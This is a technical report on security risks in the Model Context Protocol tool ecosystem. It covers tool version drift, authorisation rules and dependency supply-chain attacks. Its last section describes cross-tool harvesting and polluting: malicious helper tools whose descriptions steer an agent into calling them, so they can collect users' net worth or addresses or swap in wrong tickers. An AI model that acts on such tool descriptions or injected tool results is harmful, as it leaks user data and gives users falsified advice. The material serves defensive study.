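A client and a server can use the same protocol but have different definitions of what a tool does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) points out that protocol negotiation identifies how two programs communicate, but not which implementation of a tool will run. The server's version number is more informative. According to *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* (2026), on Daniel Vaughan's blog, the official registry requires a version number and recommends semantic versioning, in which the first number rises when a change breaks existing callers. But a server with 90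 tools has one version number for all of them, so a new number doesn't show which tools changed.

### How a valid call goes wrong

Schema drift is a change in a tool's inputs, outputs or behaviour that its callers don't know about. Suppose the stock-news tool has an optional argument called `window`, which sets how many days of news to search. The developer then changes the unit to hours and updates the description, but an agent whose host still holds the old definition sends this call:

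```json
{
  "name": "get_stock_news",
  "arguments": { "ticker": "MSFT", "window": 7 }
}
```

1. The new code accepts the call, because 7 is still a valid number for `window`.
2. It searches the last seven hours instead of the last seven days, and finds nothing.
3. It returns an empty list with no error.
4. The model tells the user that no news explains this week's fall in the share price. It has missed a profit warning from three days ago, and the user buys more shares.

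This is a fault and not a security failure, although it may cost the user money. It would be a security failure if the new version exposed data, changed something or skipped a restriction without authorisation, or if an attacker could cause the mismatch. A wrong answer can also weaken security when a protective decision depends on it. For example, the same change of unit in a tool that lists failed logins could hide a week of break-in attempts.

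Kim and Kang found that two versions of GitHub's MCP server handle the same call differently. If a call to create a repository (a store for a project's code) leaves out the `private` field, version 1.4.0 creates a private repository and version 1.3.0 creates a public one. A model that has read the 1.4.0 definition can correctly leave the field out to create a private repository. If a 1.3.0 server then handles the call, the repository will be public.

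This can happen during an ordinary update, when a service runs old and new copies side by side. Kim and Kang put two copies of each version behind a load balancer, a program that spreads requests across copies. Every call written for the new version that reached an old copy requested a public repository. An attacker who controls the routing could cause the same mismatch by withdrawing the new copies while the user decides whether to approve the call.

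A tool can also change while a call waits for approval. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a call that didn't specify a recipient, and the server changed the default recipient before the call was approved. The server announced the change, but the agent software kept the call as written. All 12 delayed calls went to the new recipient.

Stating `private: true` in the call fixes the GitHub problem because both versions apply it. Stating an option explicitly wouldn't help with an older version that lacks it. One test release of Microsoft's Azure server added a setting that turns off public network access by default. The release before it has no such setting and leaves access on.

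Sometimes a tool's behavior changes between versions even though its definition stays the same. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server, let a particular call change the database in read-only mode, but version 0.22.6 rejects the same call.

### Agreeing on the protocol version

Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* describes an explicit procedure, introduced in July 2026, for clients and servers to detect when their protocol versions differ.

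1. The client states a protocol version in every request.
2. A server that supports this version handles the request.
3. Any other server must return an `UnsupportedProtocolVersionError` that lists the versions it supports.
4. The client should retry with a version that both support, or show the user an error if there is none.

A client can also find out beforehand which versions a server supports by calling `server/discover`, which also returns the server's capabilities and identity. Every server must offer this call, but clients don't have to use it.

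The procedure works only if both sides support it. Protocol revisions up to November 2025 begin with a handshake instead, so the outcome depends on which kind each side supports.

| Client | Server | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New only | Old only | Fails, sometimes without a clear error |
| Old only | New only | Fails, because the client has no way to switch |
| Both | Old or new | Works |
| Old or new | Both | Works |

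In the first row, the old server may reject the request, not respond, or process it under the old rules. For local servers, the specification therefore recommends that the client send `server/discover` first, to detect a mismatch before any tool runs.

Most remote servers have not yet moved to the new protocol. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, drew 1,000 remote servers at random from the official registry. They sent each one an old-style and a new-style opening request in October 2026 and again in November. Of the 549 servers that revealed their protocol in November, 400 (72.9%) showed only the old one, 123 showed both and 26 showed only the new one.

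The old-only share was 79.7% in October, but the drop since then overstates how quickly servers are adopting the new protocol, because many old servers stopped responding. Among the 422 old-only servers that revealed their protocol both times, 27 had added the new one, and 16 of these were under a single domain. Some of the 27 may have supported it already, since 17 of them required a login in October before answering the new-style request.

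### The deprecation policy

The maintainers removed the handshake in a single revision, and they have promised more notice for later removals. *SEP-2596* (Delimarsky, 2026) sets out a policy under which every protocol feature is active, deprecated or removed. A deprecated feature still works, but new software should not adopt it. At least twelve months must pass between the revision that deprecates a feature and the one that removes it. The maintainers can shorten this period to 90 days if the feature has a published vulnerability or is being exploited by attackers, but only when no other fix exists.

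Previously, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no fixed period between deprecating a feature and removing it. MCP added batching, which puts several requests in one message, in March 2025 and removed it in June 2025 without a warning stage. The July 2026 revision deprecated several features, including one through which servers request text from the client's language model. Under the normal rule, MCP can't remove these before late July 2027. HTTP+SSE, an older connection method that was already deprecated, is an exception. SEP-2596 allows its removal after three months, although MCP's release announcement lists the period as a year.

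The policy covers only the protocol. A developer can rename a tool's arguments tomorrow, with no notice, and break no MCP rule.

### How the authorisation rules changed

The protocol version also affects security directly, because the rules for access tokens have changed in every revision since launch. The table draws on Dhamsania's *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (2026) and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. OAuth is a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without the user's password.

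| Revision | Main change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorisation rules |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Each token is for one particular server, which must reject tokens meant for others |
| November 2025 | A recommended way for clients to identify themselves, through a document at a web address |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorisation server sent a reply, if the reply names it, and must not reuse credentials with another one |

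The June 2025 rule stops a malicious server from obtaining a token meant for another service. The client names the intended server when it requests a token, and each server checks that the token was issued for it. An older server that skips this check may accept a token meant for another server, even if the client is up to date.

The July 2026 check also depends on both sides. An agent may deal with many authorisation servers (the services that issue tokens), and a malicious one could trick the client into handing over a login code issued by an honest one. Clients MUST check that the sender's name is the one they expected, but authorisation servers only SHOULD include it, so a client may have nothing to check. According to Model Context Protocol's post on the release candidate, clients will be expected to reject replies without the name in a future version.

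Many servers still use revisions that predate some of these rules. In the November round, Wang and colleagues requested the November 2025 revision through the old handshake, and 523 servers replied. Of these, 185 (35%) responded with an earlier revision, including 17 that responded with the original, which had no authorisation rules.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports an April 2026 scan of the public internet that found 12,520 MCP services. Of these, 89.4% reported the March 2025 revision of the protocol and 8.3% the original. Censys describes the March 2025 revision as the latest, although two newer ones existed by the time of the scan. Under the old handshake, a server uses the version the client requests if it supports it, so the 89.4% may partly reflect what the scanner requested.

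None of these figures measures how many servers break the newer rules. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) suggests that the rapid changes may help explain why servers comply so unevenly. Even a server that uses a recent protocol version may not require a login, because authorisation is optional in MCP. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that seven of the servers hosted outside the Smithery platform (35%) allowed access without a login, compared with none on Smithery, which requires a login for every server it hosts. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a hosting platform's defaults can matter more than each developer's choices.

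Supporting both protocols can also leave a server with two sets of access rules. In October, 37 servers required a login for the new-style discovery request but accepted the old handshake without one. A successful handshake doesn't prove that the server would run a tool without a login, but an administrator who adds a login to the new interface should check that the old one requires it too.

### Version numbers for tools

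The Model Context Protocol (MCP) still has no standard version field for tools, and the changes listed for its next revision don't add one. Developers can put a version in the tool's name, as in `DATA_EXPORT_v2`, one of the specification's examples of valid names. A call to a withdrawn version then fails visibly. But while the old and new versions are both available, the model has two nearly identical tools to choose from and may pick the wrong one unless the host hides it.

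Two proposals would make tool versions part of the protocol. SEP-1575 would give tools semantic version numbers, so clients could tell compatible changes from breaking ones. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) explains that SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a hash for every tool. The two would be more useful together, because version numbers depend on the developer's judgement of what counts as breaking, and hashes can reveal any change in the content they cover but not whether old calls still work.

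Both proposals were open in the spring of 2026. Neither is on Model Context Protocol's list of accepted and final proposals, whose newest entry dates from October. MCP Hangar, which makes software for controlling MCP traffic, decided in May to build support for hashes without waiting. Its design requires an administrator to approve each new hash. The team decided against automatically approving the first hash seen because that would also approve a tool that was malicious from the start.

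In *MCP Schema Evolution*, a talk at the 2026 MCP Dev Summit in Bengaluru, Sardana presented a fuller scheme that developers could adopt without changing the protocol.

- A minor version may only add things, such as an optional argument or an extra field in the result.
- A major version is necessary for anything that breaks old calls, such as a renamed argument, a new required argument or a different type.
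- The old version stays available beside the new one, with a deprecation mark and a sunset date at least 90 days away.
- Automated tests block any release that makes a breaking change under an existing version.
- An adapter on the client's side translates old argument names into new ones while agents migrate.

Sardana's example is a tool that lists the programs running on a cluster of computers. Version 2 renames the tool's optional filter from `selector` to `label_selector`. If an agent sends the old name to version 2, a server that ignores unknown arguments drops the filter and returns every program. The adapter prevents this by renaming the argument before the call leaves the client.

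The scheme's main gap is that it misses changes in meaning. Sardana's list of breaking changes covers names, types, required fields and the shape of results, all of which a program can check by comparing schemas. The change of `window` from days to hours and a different default for a missing `private` field don't alter any of these. Developers need to treat such changes as major versions too, and a person has to spot them.

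GitLab's *Establish a versioning system for MCP tools* proposes a simpler rule for the company's own tools. Starting with GitLab 18.6, only the current version and the one before it would be supported. This limits the number of old versions GitLab has to maintain, but the time agents have to migrate depends on how often new versions appear. A version would stop working six months after its release if new versions came out every three months, and after only two months if they came out monthly.

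Some developers have the server notify the model of changes. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026) describes a platform that detects when a client holds old definitions and adds a message to the tool's result. The model adopts the new instructions without telling the user if the change is small, but stops and asks the user to reconnect if it is a breaking one. This needs no new client software, but it relies on the model following instructions in a tool result, as prompt injection does. A model well defended against prompt injection might ignore the message, and one that follows it could also follow instructions from a malicious server.

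### Mismatches without an error message

An agent can recover from a version mismatch more easily if the tool reports an error. MCP results have a flag for this, `isError`, but many servers don't use it properly. In Microsoft Research's survey of MCP servers, GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 (59%) of 5,983 results without the flag as describing an error. One web-search tool returned the text "error: job" as an ordinary result.

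The survey didn't count how many of these errors came from version mismatches, and the rate may be lower in normal use than in its automated tests. But if the rate is even close to this, a host can't treat a missing error flag as proof that a call worked.

These results at least mentioned an error, unlike the empty list in the `window` example. Agents are worse at noticing failures that come with no error message. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of code repairs after interface changes, cites an experiment in which Kraishan put faults into tools. In that experiment, agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

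In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 212 tasks with full, partial or no tool documentation. GPT-4o completed 64.9% of the tasks with full documentation and 62.4% with none, while the largest Qwen2.5 model fell from 62.0% to 56.9%. For eight of the nine models, removing the descriptions of the arguments reduced performance more than removing the description of what the tool does.

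The researchers then inserted a faulty call into partly finished tasks, to see whether the agent would notice and recover.

| Model | Drop in completed tasks after a wrong argument name | Drop after a wrong argument value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 2.2 points | 13.0 points |
| InternLM2.5, 20 billion parameters | 12.0 points | 20.3 points |

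Xiong and colleagues observed that agents tend to trust the response to a call with wrong arguments and carry on. A wrong value may produce no error at all, as with the old value of `window`. The models tested are at least two years old, and GPT-4o already coped fairly well, so current models are probably affected less. But the experiment may understate the effect of drift, because an agent with outdated documentation has a reason to believe its wrong value is right.

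### Tests, checks and refusals

A contract test sends a tool a fixed call and checks that the answer still has the expected meaning. For the stock-news tool, the test could request seven days of headlines about a large company and check that some are more than a day old. Schema validation takes less work. The server checks that the arguments fit the input schema, and the client checks that the result fits the output schema, if the tool has one.

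| Change to the tool | Schema validation | Contract test |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed optional argument | Catches it if the schema forbids unknown arguments | Catches it if a test uses the argument |
| Required field missing from the result | Catches it if the output schema lists the field | Catches it |
| `window` means hours instead of days | Misses it | Catches it if a test checks the dates |
| New default for a missing `private` field | Usually misses it | Catches it if a test checks who can see the new repository |

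Contract tests take work to write and maintain, and a tool that changes data needs a separate test account. A few tests are not enough. Chen and colleagues tested ProbeID, which compares a tool's answers with stored ones. It rejected only three of the seven tools whose behaviour had changed, and three of the four it missed had just one stored test request.

Validation uses little computing time, but strict schemas reject old calls that might have worked well enough. Validation also carries a small risk because the schema comes from the server. The July 2026 revision allows more complex schemas, so it includes instructions for implementers not to follow links to outside schemas automatically and to limit validation time.

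A host can try to repair a rejected call. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies a method that corrects invalid calls after a tool's arguments or description have changed. The method assumes that the tool still does the same thing and starts only when a call is invalid, so it would not change the `window` call.

For calls with serious consequences, the host can refuse to run a call on any version except the one shown to the model. This is safe, but it also blocks calls that the version change wouldn't have affected. Kim and Kang showed this with six calls that were waiting when GitHub's server changed version. The host would have refused all six, although only the three that left out the `private` field would have made repositories public. The other three would have kept them private.

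| Rule | Safe calls completed | Unsafe calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the other version | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Refuse any other version | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Check what each call would do there | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The last rule, Kim and Kang's own system, determines a call's effect from the tool's source code, but someone must first write and review a profile of each tool. In a test on 32 releases of four servers, the system used these profiles to handle 29 releases automatically and referred the other three to a person. The method can't be used for a remote server whose operator keeps the code private. In that case, the host can discard any waiting call when the tool's definition changes and have the model write it again, which requires another model request and perhaps another approval.

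A client that accepted only the new protocol would have failed to connect to 400 of the 549 servers in the November sample by Wang and colleagues, who therefore recommend that clients which need to reach many servers keep the old handshake. An organisation that uses only a few servers, all of them up to date, can turn it off.

### Retiring old tools

Old versions often survive because nobody is responsible for removing them. *MCP Just Handed You a Deprecation Policy. Steal It* (Nwodo, 2026) describes how this happens in companies. A team adds a better tool but leaves the old one running so that nothing breaks. The person who added the old tool then changes jobs, and the tool keeps giving slightly wrong answers. Nwodo writes from experience and gives no measurements, but the remedy takes little effort. Every tool gets a named owner, a recorded version and, once a replacement exists, a published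 retirement date.

Retiring old versions also removes their security flaws. As long as a company keeps a copy of DBHub 0.22.2 running for one old agent, any call that reaches it can still bypass read-only mode. A rollback after a failed update can bring such flaws back, so administrators should block versions with known flaws even as fallbacks.

Retiring an old tool disrupts whoever still depends on it. Before the retirement date, the owner can search the call records for agents that still use the tool and tell the people who run them. Records from the last month may miss some agents, such as one that runs only when the company closes its accounts for the year. On the retirement date, the gateway should start refusing calls to the tool, and the owner should shut down the server and cancel its access tokens.

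## The software packages that tools depend on

A server can keep the same version number for months while much of the code it runs changes. Most servers use software packages written by other people, and the server's version number doesn't cover them.

### What a package runner does

Many local servers start through a package runner, a command that downloads a package and runs it in one step. `npx` does this for JavaScript packages and `uvx` for Python ones. To start version 1.4.0 of the stock-news server, a settings file might contain this:

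```json
{
  "command": "uvx",
  "args": ["stock-news-server@1.4.0"]
}
```

When the user opens the AI application, it runs the command.

1. The runner looks for an environment (a folder of installed packages) that it built earlier for this server. If it finds a usable one, it skips to step 5.
2. Otherwise, it downloads the server's package from PyPI.
3. It reads the list of other packages that the server needs. Each entry usually allows a range of versions, such as 2.0 or later.
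4. It picks a version of each package, normally the newest in the range, and does the same for the packages that those packages need.
5. It runs the server with the permissions of the user's account.

The packages on the server's own list are its direct dependencies. A package that the server uses only through another package is a transitive dependency. Here is a small made-up tree:

```text
stock-news-server      exactly 1.4.0
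├── web-client         2.0 or later
│   └── url-reader     1.3 or later
└── mcp-kit            1.2 or later
    └── token-check    3.0 or later
```

Suppose the runner builds this tree on Monday with version 1.3.4 of `url-reader`. On Wednesday, an attacker steals the password of that package's maintainer and releases version 1.3.5, which copies the user's keys. If the runner rebuilds the tree on Thursday, it installs 1.3.5. The settings file and the server's own code haven't changed since Monday, so checking either would find nothing. The server's developer couldn't prevent this by requiring one exact version of `web-client`, because `web-client` sets the range for `url-reader`.

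### One version number, fifteen sets of packages

The network-security company Corelight measured this drift in its own lab. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* that one server fixed to a single release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software kit.

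Every server entry in the lab specified an exact release, package version or source-code commit. One community project also supplied a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package in the dependency tree. But `uvx` ignored the lock file and installed from the looser list of declared dependencies, so it selected versions of about 60 packages again each time it rebuilt the environment.

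The lab's AI assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a stored environment, but the cache still held 19 builds of the same release, about one for every two days. This frequency matters because a malicious release may be public for only minutes or hours. Suppose a bad version of some package in the tree is available for h hours, and each of m workstations rebuilds its environment every 48 hours, at times independent of the others. The chance that at least one workstation installs the bad version is

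P = 1 − (1 − h/48)ᵐ

For a release that stays up for two hours, this gives about a 4% chance that a single workstation is affected, and a 99% chance that at least one is affected in a company with 100. If the registry removes the release after 30 minutes, the chances fall to 1% and 65%.

Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch packages from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or image build. The sample is small and not random. The risk also varies among these cases, because a server that fetches packages only at installation changes much less often than one that can do so at any launch.

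Kraishan's census of the official MCP registry gives a far lower figure for a related weakness, unpinned dependencies, which a scanner found in 425 of 14,353 servers (2.96%, or 2.75% after correction for false alarms). The scanner searched the projects' manifests, the files in which developers declare dependencies, mainly for packages with no version limit. A range like "2.0 or later, but below 3" can pass that test and still admit new code. The census also didn't check how users install the servers, which is what caused Corelight's problem. Its figure is therefore not an estimate of how many servers can change while their own version stays fixed.

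### One package under many servers

A user who installs servers from ten unrelated publishers may get the same package with all ten. On 8 September 2025, an attacker used one maintainer's npm account to publish malicious versions of 18 packages, including `debug` and `chalk`. The 18 packages had more than two billion downloads a week in total. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* explains that they were indirect dependencies of the official MCP software kit for TypeScript. Any server built with that kit could have installed the malicious versions, even if its publisher was honest.

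The malicious code mainly tried to steal cryptocurrency, and npm removed it quickly. Stacklok, which makes software for running MCP servers, found many npm-based servers at risk in a quick scan, but gives no percentage and no count of actual infections. The attackers released their code as patch versions, the smallest kind of update, so even a narrow version range that accepted only bug fixes would have let it in.

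A second npm campaign, Shai-Hulud, followed within days. It stole data and tried to spread itself to other packages. In June 2026, a variant reached Python developers through PyPI. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* lists 23 malicious package versions from one wave of that attack. Six were altered releases of genuine bioinformatics packages. Nine were releases of five packages with MCP in their names, such as `openai-mcp` and `langchain-core-mcp`. SC Media says the attackers created these five packages themselves.

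A developer, or a coding agent working for one, had to install those nine by name, as with the fake servers in public marketplaces, rather than getting them through the official software kit. The malware searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, the settings of AI developer tools and the tokens that let a developer publish packages. With a stolen publishing token, an attacker can release a malicious version of a package that others already depend on. By the time of Socket's report, the wider campaign had affected 411 package versions on npm and 60 on PyPI.

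One of the packages, `langchain-core-mcp`, lacked the program it was supposed to start. Socket could not tell whether this was a mistake or half of a two-part attack, so the number of malicious packages doesn't show how many worked.

This danger predates MCP. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites research by Zimmermann and colleagues which found that one vulnerable npm package could expose hundreds of thousands of dependent projects. For MCP, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) counted the libraries that servers declare and concluded that the ecosystem remains highly vulnerable to supply-chain attacks. Such a count misses the packages that those libraries themselves depend on, like `url-reader` in the example.

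AI applications also depend on shared code. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub and found that 81.1% use an official MCP software development kit. There are separate kits for seven programming languages, which limits how many applications any one bad package can affect. No large study appears to have installed thousands of MCP servers and checked their full dependency trees for known flaws, so we don't know how common those flaws are.

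### Locking the whole tree

The first remedy is a lock file with hashes. An installer that follows the lock file fetches version 1.3.4 of `url-reader` on Thursday, just as it did on Monday, and rejects any file whose hash doesn't match the recorded one. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *In Defence of Lockfiles* that two machines installing the same commit get the same versions, even if a new release appears in between. Lock files also help reviewers, because every version change appears as an edit to the file.

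A lock file doesn't help if the installer ignores it, as `uvx` did in Corelight's lab. It also doesn't help if the developer creates it on Thursday, because it then records the malicious version, and every later installation that uses the file installs that version.

An attacker can also include lock-file edits in a change proposed to a public project. For this reason, *Security Model*, the security policy of one MCP server project, tells maintainers not to enable an option that skips checks on lock files the package manager already trusts. The project's automated builds therefore repeat the checks on every installation.

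### Installing once and starting the server directly

Corelight took the package runner out of the launch. For each of five servers, the team chose one source-code commit, installed the server once from a lock file with hashes and switched off update checks. The assistant then started the installed program directly. For the stock-news server, the setting would look something like this:

```json
{
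  "command": "/opt/mcp/stock-news/bin/stock-news-server"
}
```

Over the next two weeks, the assistant started the five servers 457 times, and no server's list of installed packages changed from the day of installation. Five servers is a small sample, but the result is convincing because starting the program no longer involves choosing or downloading packages. The test covered only servers installed on the company's own machine. A remote server's operator can still change its packages at any time.

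When the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions `uvx` would have installed, including some that were important for security. The lock file protected the server from new malicious releases but also kept it from getting fixes.

A frozen copy of a server can miss security fixes. The reference Git server, which lets an agent work with a code repository, has a setting meant to confine it to one repository. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) describes how a specially placed file could get the server past that limit until the release of 28 October 2026. A copy frozen in September still has the flaw, and its owner may go on relying on the setting.

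Some servers will never get a fix, whether frozen or not. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents install abandoned servers that appeared in their training data, and that serious flaws in these servers remain unfixed. The remedy is to replace them.

Nesbitt was replying to the developer Mike McQuaid, who had suggested that lock files might have been a bad idea because people should keep their dependencies up to date. Nesbitt agrees about regular updates but defends lock files. Developers can freeze versions and still keep them current if they deliberately update the lock file, test the result and install it again. Freezing a server and then forgetting about it is dangerous because its known flaws accumulate, and attackers can read about them too.

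James Lagermann, who led the Corelight work, checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning. He recommends that administrators who use other people's servers follow the maintainers' advice on updates. A nightly check is easy to automate, but somebody still has to test the new version and deal with whatever it breaks.

### An inventory of components

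A nightly check needs a complete list of what is installed. The standard form is a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components, their versions and how they depend on one another. A scanner can compare this list with public databases of known flaws. The list has to include transitive dependencies, or the scanner will miss a flaw in `url-reader`, which isn't in the stock-news server's own list of dependencies.

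After an attack, the inventory also shows which servers contain the affected package. In September 2025, an organisation with an inventory could have searched it for the malicious version of `debug` instead of inspecting every server. KubeDojo's *Supply Chain Defense Guide* also suggests using the inventory to stop a build automatically when an unapproved transitive dependency appears. This check would not catch a malicious version of a package already in the dependency tree.

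Finding all the servers to put in the inventory is difficult. Majeed and colleagues found that 85.2% of MCP applications keep their server list in a file, but the file's name varies between applications. A program that searches employees' computers for servers must therefore handle the different ways that applications store their lists.

*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that an ordinary bill of materials omits what a server presents to the model, and proposes adding the tool names, descriptions, argument schemas and approval steps. One record would then show changes to both code and definitions, which is useful when a new server version alters both.

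A scan for known flaws can't recognise a malicious package that nobody has reported yet. OWASP's *MCP04:2025*, part of a guide to MCP security risks, recommends also scanning the code for malicious indicators. Code scans can miss malware too. Some of the June 2026 packages hid the malicious part in compiled files, so a review of the Python source wouldn't find it. The malware also contained text apparently meant to make an AI scanner refuse to analyse it, although Socket notes that conventional detection methods still worked.

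### Internal copies and a waiting period

An organisation can make every installation use an internal mirror, its own store of approved packages. This also protects against dependency confusion, an attack described in *MCP-38* in which somebody publishes a malicious public package under the name of a company's internal one. If the installer can reach only the mirror, and the mirror never fetches packages with internal names from the public registry, the installer can't download the malicious package. A mirror that automatically downloads whatever the public registry offers gives much less protection, because it passes on malicious releases too.

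Internal copies also keep servers working when a public registry blocks a package after an attack. After an attacker compromised version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM, a package for calling language models, PyPI quarantined every version. KubeDojo's guide notes that this broke builds even for projects that had pinned a safe version, because they could no longer download it. Bishop Fox recommends keeping local copies of dependencies, using lock files and checking the dependencies' hashes.

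A waiting period reduces the chance of copying a bad release into the mirror. The installer ignores any version younger than, say, three days, which gives security companies and other users time to find malicious ones. The main argument for waiting is that malicious releases can be detected quickly. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* reports that attackers published the six altered packages in under a minute and that the security company quarantined all of them within half an hour, so even a one-day wait would have been more than enough.

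Attacks could still be discovered if everybody waited before installing new releases, because security companies examine releases without waiting for victims. A more serious weakness of waiting is that some attacks take longer to find. The altered postmark-mcp release had been public for eight days when Koi reported it, so a seven-day wait would have ended a day too soon.

A waiting period also delays security fixes, and attackers may start using a flaw as soon as the fix reveals it. *Security Model* allows an exception for urgent patches, limited to a particular version. A person should check that the flaw and its fix are genuine before granting the exception, since an attacker could label a malicious release as an emergency patch.

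### Isolating each server

Some bad packages will get through, so the last measure is to limit what they can reach. A container, which is an isolated environment with its own files, can hold a server and all its packages. Stacklok's own product, ToolHive, runs every server in a container and can restrict which addresses the server contacts.

For the stock-news server, this could work very well. The container would hold no SSH keys, publishing tokens or private documents for a malicious `url-reader` to steal, though the package could still falsify the headlines. The packages also have to be installed inside the container, because an installer that fetches them on the user's own machine may run some of their code there.

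Each server needs its own container. If ten servers share one, a bad package in the stock-news server can read the email server's access token. The container also must not have access to the container software's controls, since a program with those controls can start new containers with much wider access. The June 2026 malware looked for access to these controls.

Stacklok calls container isolation an effective defence against the 2025 attack, especially when combined with network limits, but it reports no test of this defence and sells a product based on container isolation. The reasoning is sound for a server that needs little access, but weaker for servers like those in Corelight's lab, which connected to the company's firewall and ten other management systems over 1,600 times in one week. A malicious package inside the server that connects to the firewall could use that server's credentials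 and permitted connection. Giving the server a token that can read the firewall's settings but not change them would limit the damage, provided the agent's task doesn't require changes.

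## When one tool inserts itself into another tool's work

A container can stop the stock-news server from opening the email server's files, but the agent still passes data from one tool to the next. The agent also decides the order in which its tools run during a task, which is called its control flow. The model chooses this order partly from the tool descriptions, so a publisher can influence when a tool runs by changing its description.

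In *Les Dissonances*, Li and colleagues showed how a malicious tool can use this influence to get itself called alongside a legitimate one. They named the attack cross-tool harvesting and polluting (XTHP). Harvesting means collecting data the malicious tool doesn't need, and polluting means falsifying what the legitimate tool receives or returns. The attack doesn't require a flaw in the legitimate tool's code.

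### A helper for the finance-news tool

LangChain and LlamaIndex both offer a Yahoo Finance news tool that, like `get_stock_news`, takes a ticker symbol. Users usually give a company's name instead, so the agent has to turn "Apple" into AAPL. Li and colleagues added a tool described as doing this conversion, and the agent called it before the news tool, even though the agent's model, GPT-4o-mini, could supply the tickers without it.

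Calling the helper is reasonable, since a model's knowledge can be out of date and looking up a ticker is usually safer than relying on memory. But the model can't tell from the definition whether the helper is malicious.

In a talk on the study, Li and colleagues use the example of a user who has a net worth of $3,000 and asks whether to buy Apple shares now. The helper takes two arguments, the company's name and the user's net worth. Converting a name to a ticker requires only the name, but the model also fills in the net worth because the helper lists it as an argument and the figure is in the context. The helper then returns APLD, the ticker of a different company, Applied Digital.

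| Step | Without the helper | With the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Ticker | AAPL, from the model's own knowledge | APLD, from the helper |
| News | About Apple | About Applied Digital |
| Share price | $230 | $36 |
| Advice | Wait, the shares cost too much | Buy now |

The news and price tools return correct data for the ticker they receive, so their records contain no errors. The figures in the talk are illustrative, but a malicious tool caused a similar error in the researchers' tests by replacing Netflix's ticker with Nike's.

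The helper receives only the arguments that the model sends, so its description, or the names and descriptions of its arguments, must prompt the model to include the data. The model may then send it the user's words or the results of earlier tools. In another test, a tool presented as a location checker for an airport search obtained the user's physical address whenever the agent had it in its context or task history.

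### Running before or after the honest tool

An XTHP attack has two stages. The malicious tool first gets into the control flow, either as a predecessor that runs just before the legitimate tool or as a successor that runs just after it. It then harvests data, pollutes data or does both.

| Position | What it can harvest | What it can pollute |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | The user's request and earlier results | The input that the honest tool will receive |
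| Successor | The honest tool's results as well | Those results, before they reach the user |

The ticker helper is a predecessor. Li and colleagues also built a successor, which was described as validating financial data but raised the reported stock price by 10%. An attacker can also try to replace the legitimate tool altogether, by describing a malicious one in wording that makes models choose it over a similar tool.

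### What a helper can claim to do

The model needs a reason to call the extra tool, and the legitimate tool's input requirements often provide one. The ticker helper exploits missing information. A malicious helper could exploit the same gap when a flight-search tool expects airport codes or a Wikidata tool expects an item's identifier.

Other helpers are presented as tools for putting data into the right format. LangChain's YouTube search tool takes one piece of text with the search terms and the number of results, separated by a comma. Li and colleagues' agent called a helper that was supposed to prepare this text. The helper did so correctly for most requests, but when a request mentioned a particular election candidate, it changed the search terms to look for a scandal.

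Common formats give an attacker more targets, because a tool described as a checker for JSON or web addresses can attach itself to any tool that uses that format. In the researchers' test, the agent called a JSON checker before a command-line tool whether or not the checker checked anything.

External services often fail, and an agent tends to call a helper tool described as explaining the failure. An agent may also call a supposed security check before it runs a database query. A tool described as screening prompts for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules) can run at the start of almost any task, and it receives the user's whole prompt.

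Many honest tools prepare or check another tool's data, so a reviewer can't reject every tool that offers to do so. Forceful wording isn't a reliable sign of malice either, because some popular honest tools have descriptions with all-caps instructions that the model must use them. A publisher can also wait until after the review to add the misleading description, as in a rug pull.

### The two formal properties

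Li and colleagues define two properties that a malicious tool needs. Using their notation from earlier, let t_mal be the malicious tool and T the set of legitimate tools. The first property, context-aligned execution, is

exec(T, Sᵢ) ≈ exec(T ∪ {t_mal}, Sᵢ) for every context Sᵢ

The sign ≈ means that the output's meaning still fits the task when the malicious tool takes part, though the output may be wrong. When the agent needs a ticker, APLD fits because it is a ticker, even though it belongs to the wrong company. An instruction to email the user's files would not fit.

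The second property is tool-selection hijacking. Let T\* be the set of legitimate tools that the model is most likely to choose in context Sᵢ. The malicious tool has this property if

Pr(T\* ∪ {t_mal} | Sᵢ) ≥ Pr(T\* | Sᵢ) + ε, where ε > 0

This means the model is more likely to choose those tools together with the malicious one than to choose them alone. For example, if the agent uses only the news tool in 20% of runs and uses the helper with it in 75%, the condition holds with ε = 0.55.

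A legitimate ticker converter can also meet both conditions, since it returns tickers and the model tends to choose it. The conditions therefore explain why the attack works, but a scanner can't use them to separate malicious helpers from useful ones. To do that, the scanner would have to check what the tool does with the data and whether its answers are correct.

### What the Chord scanner found

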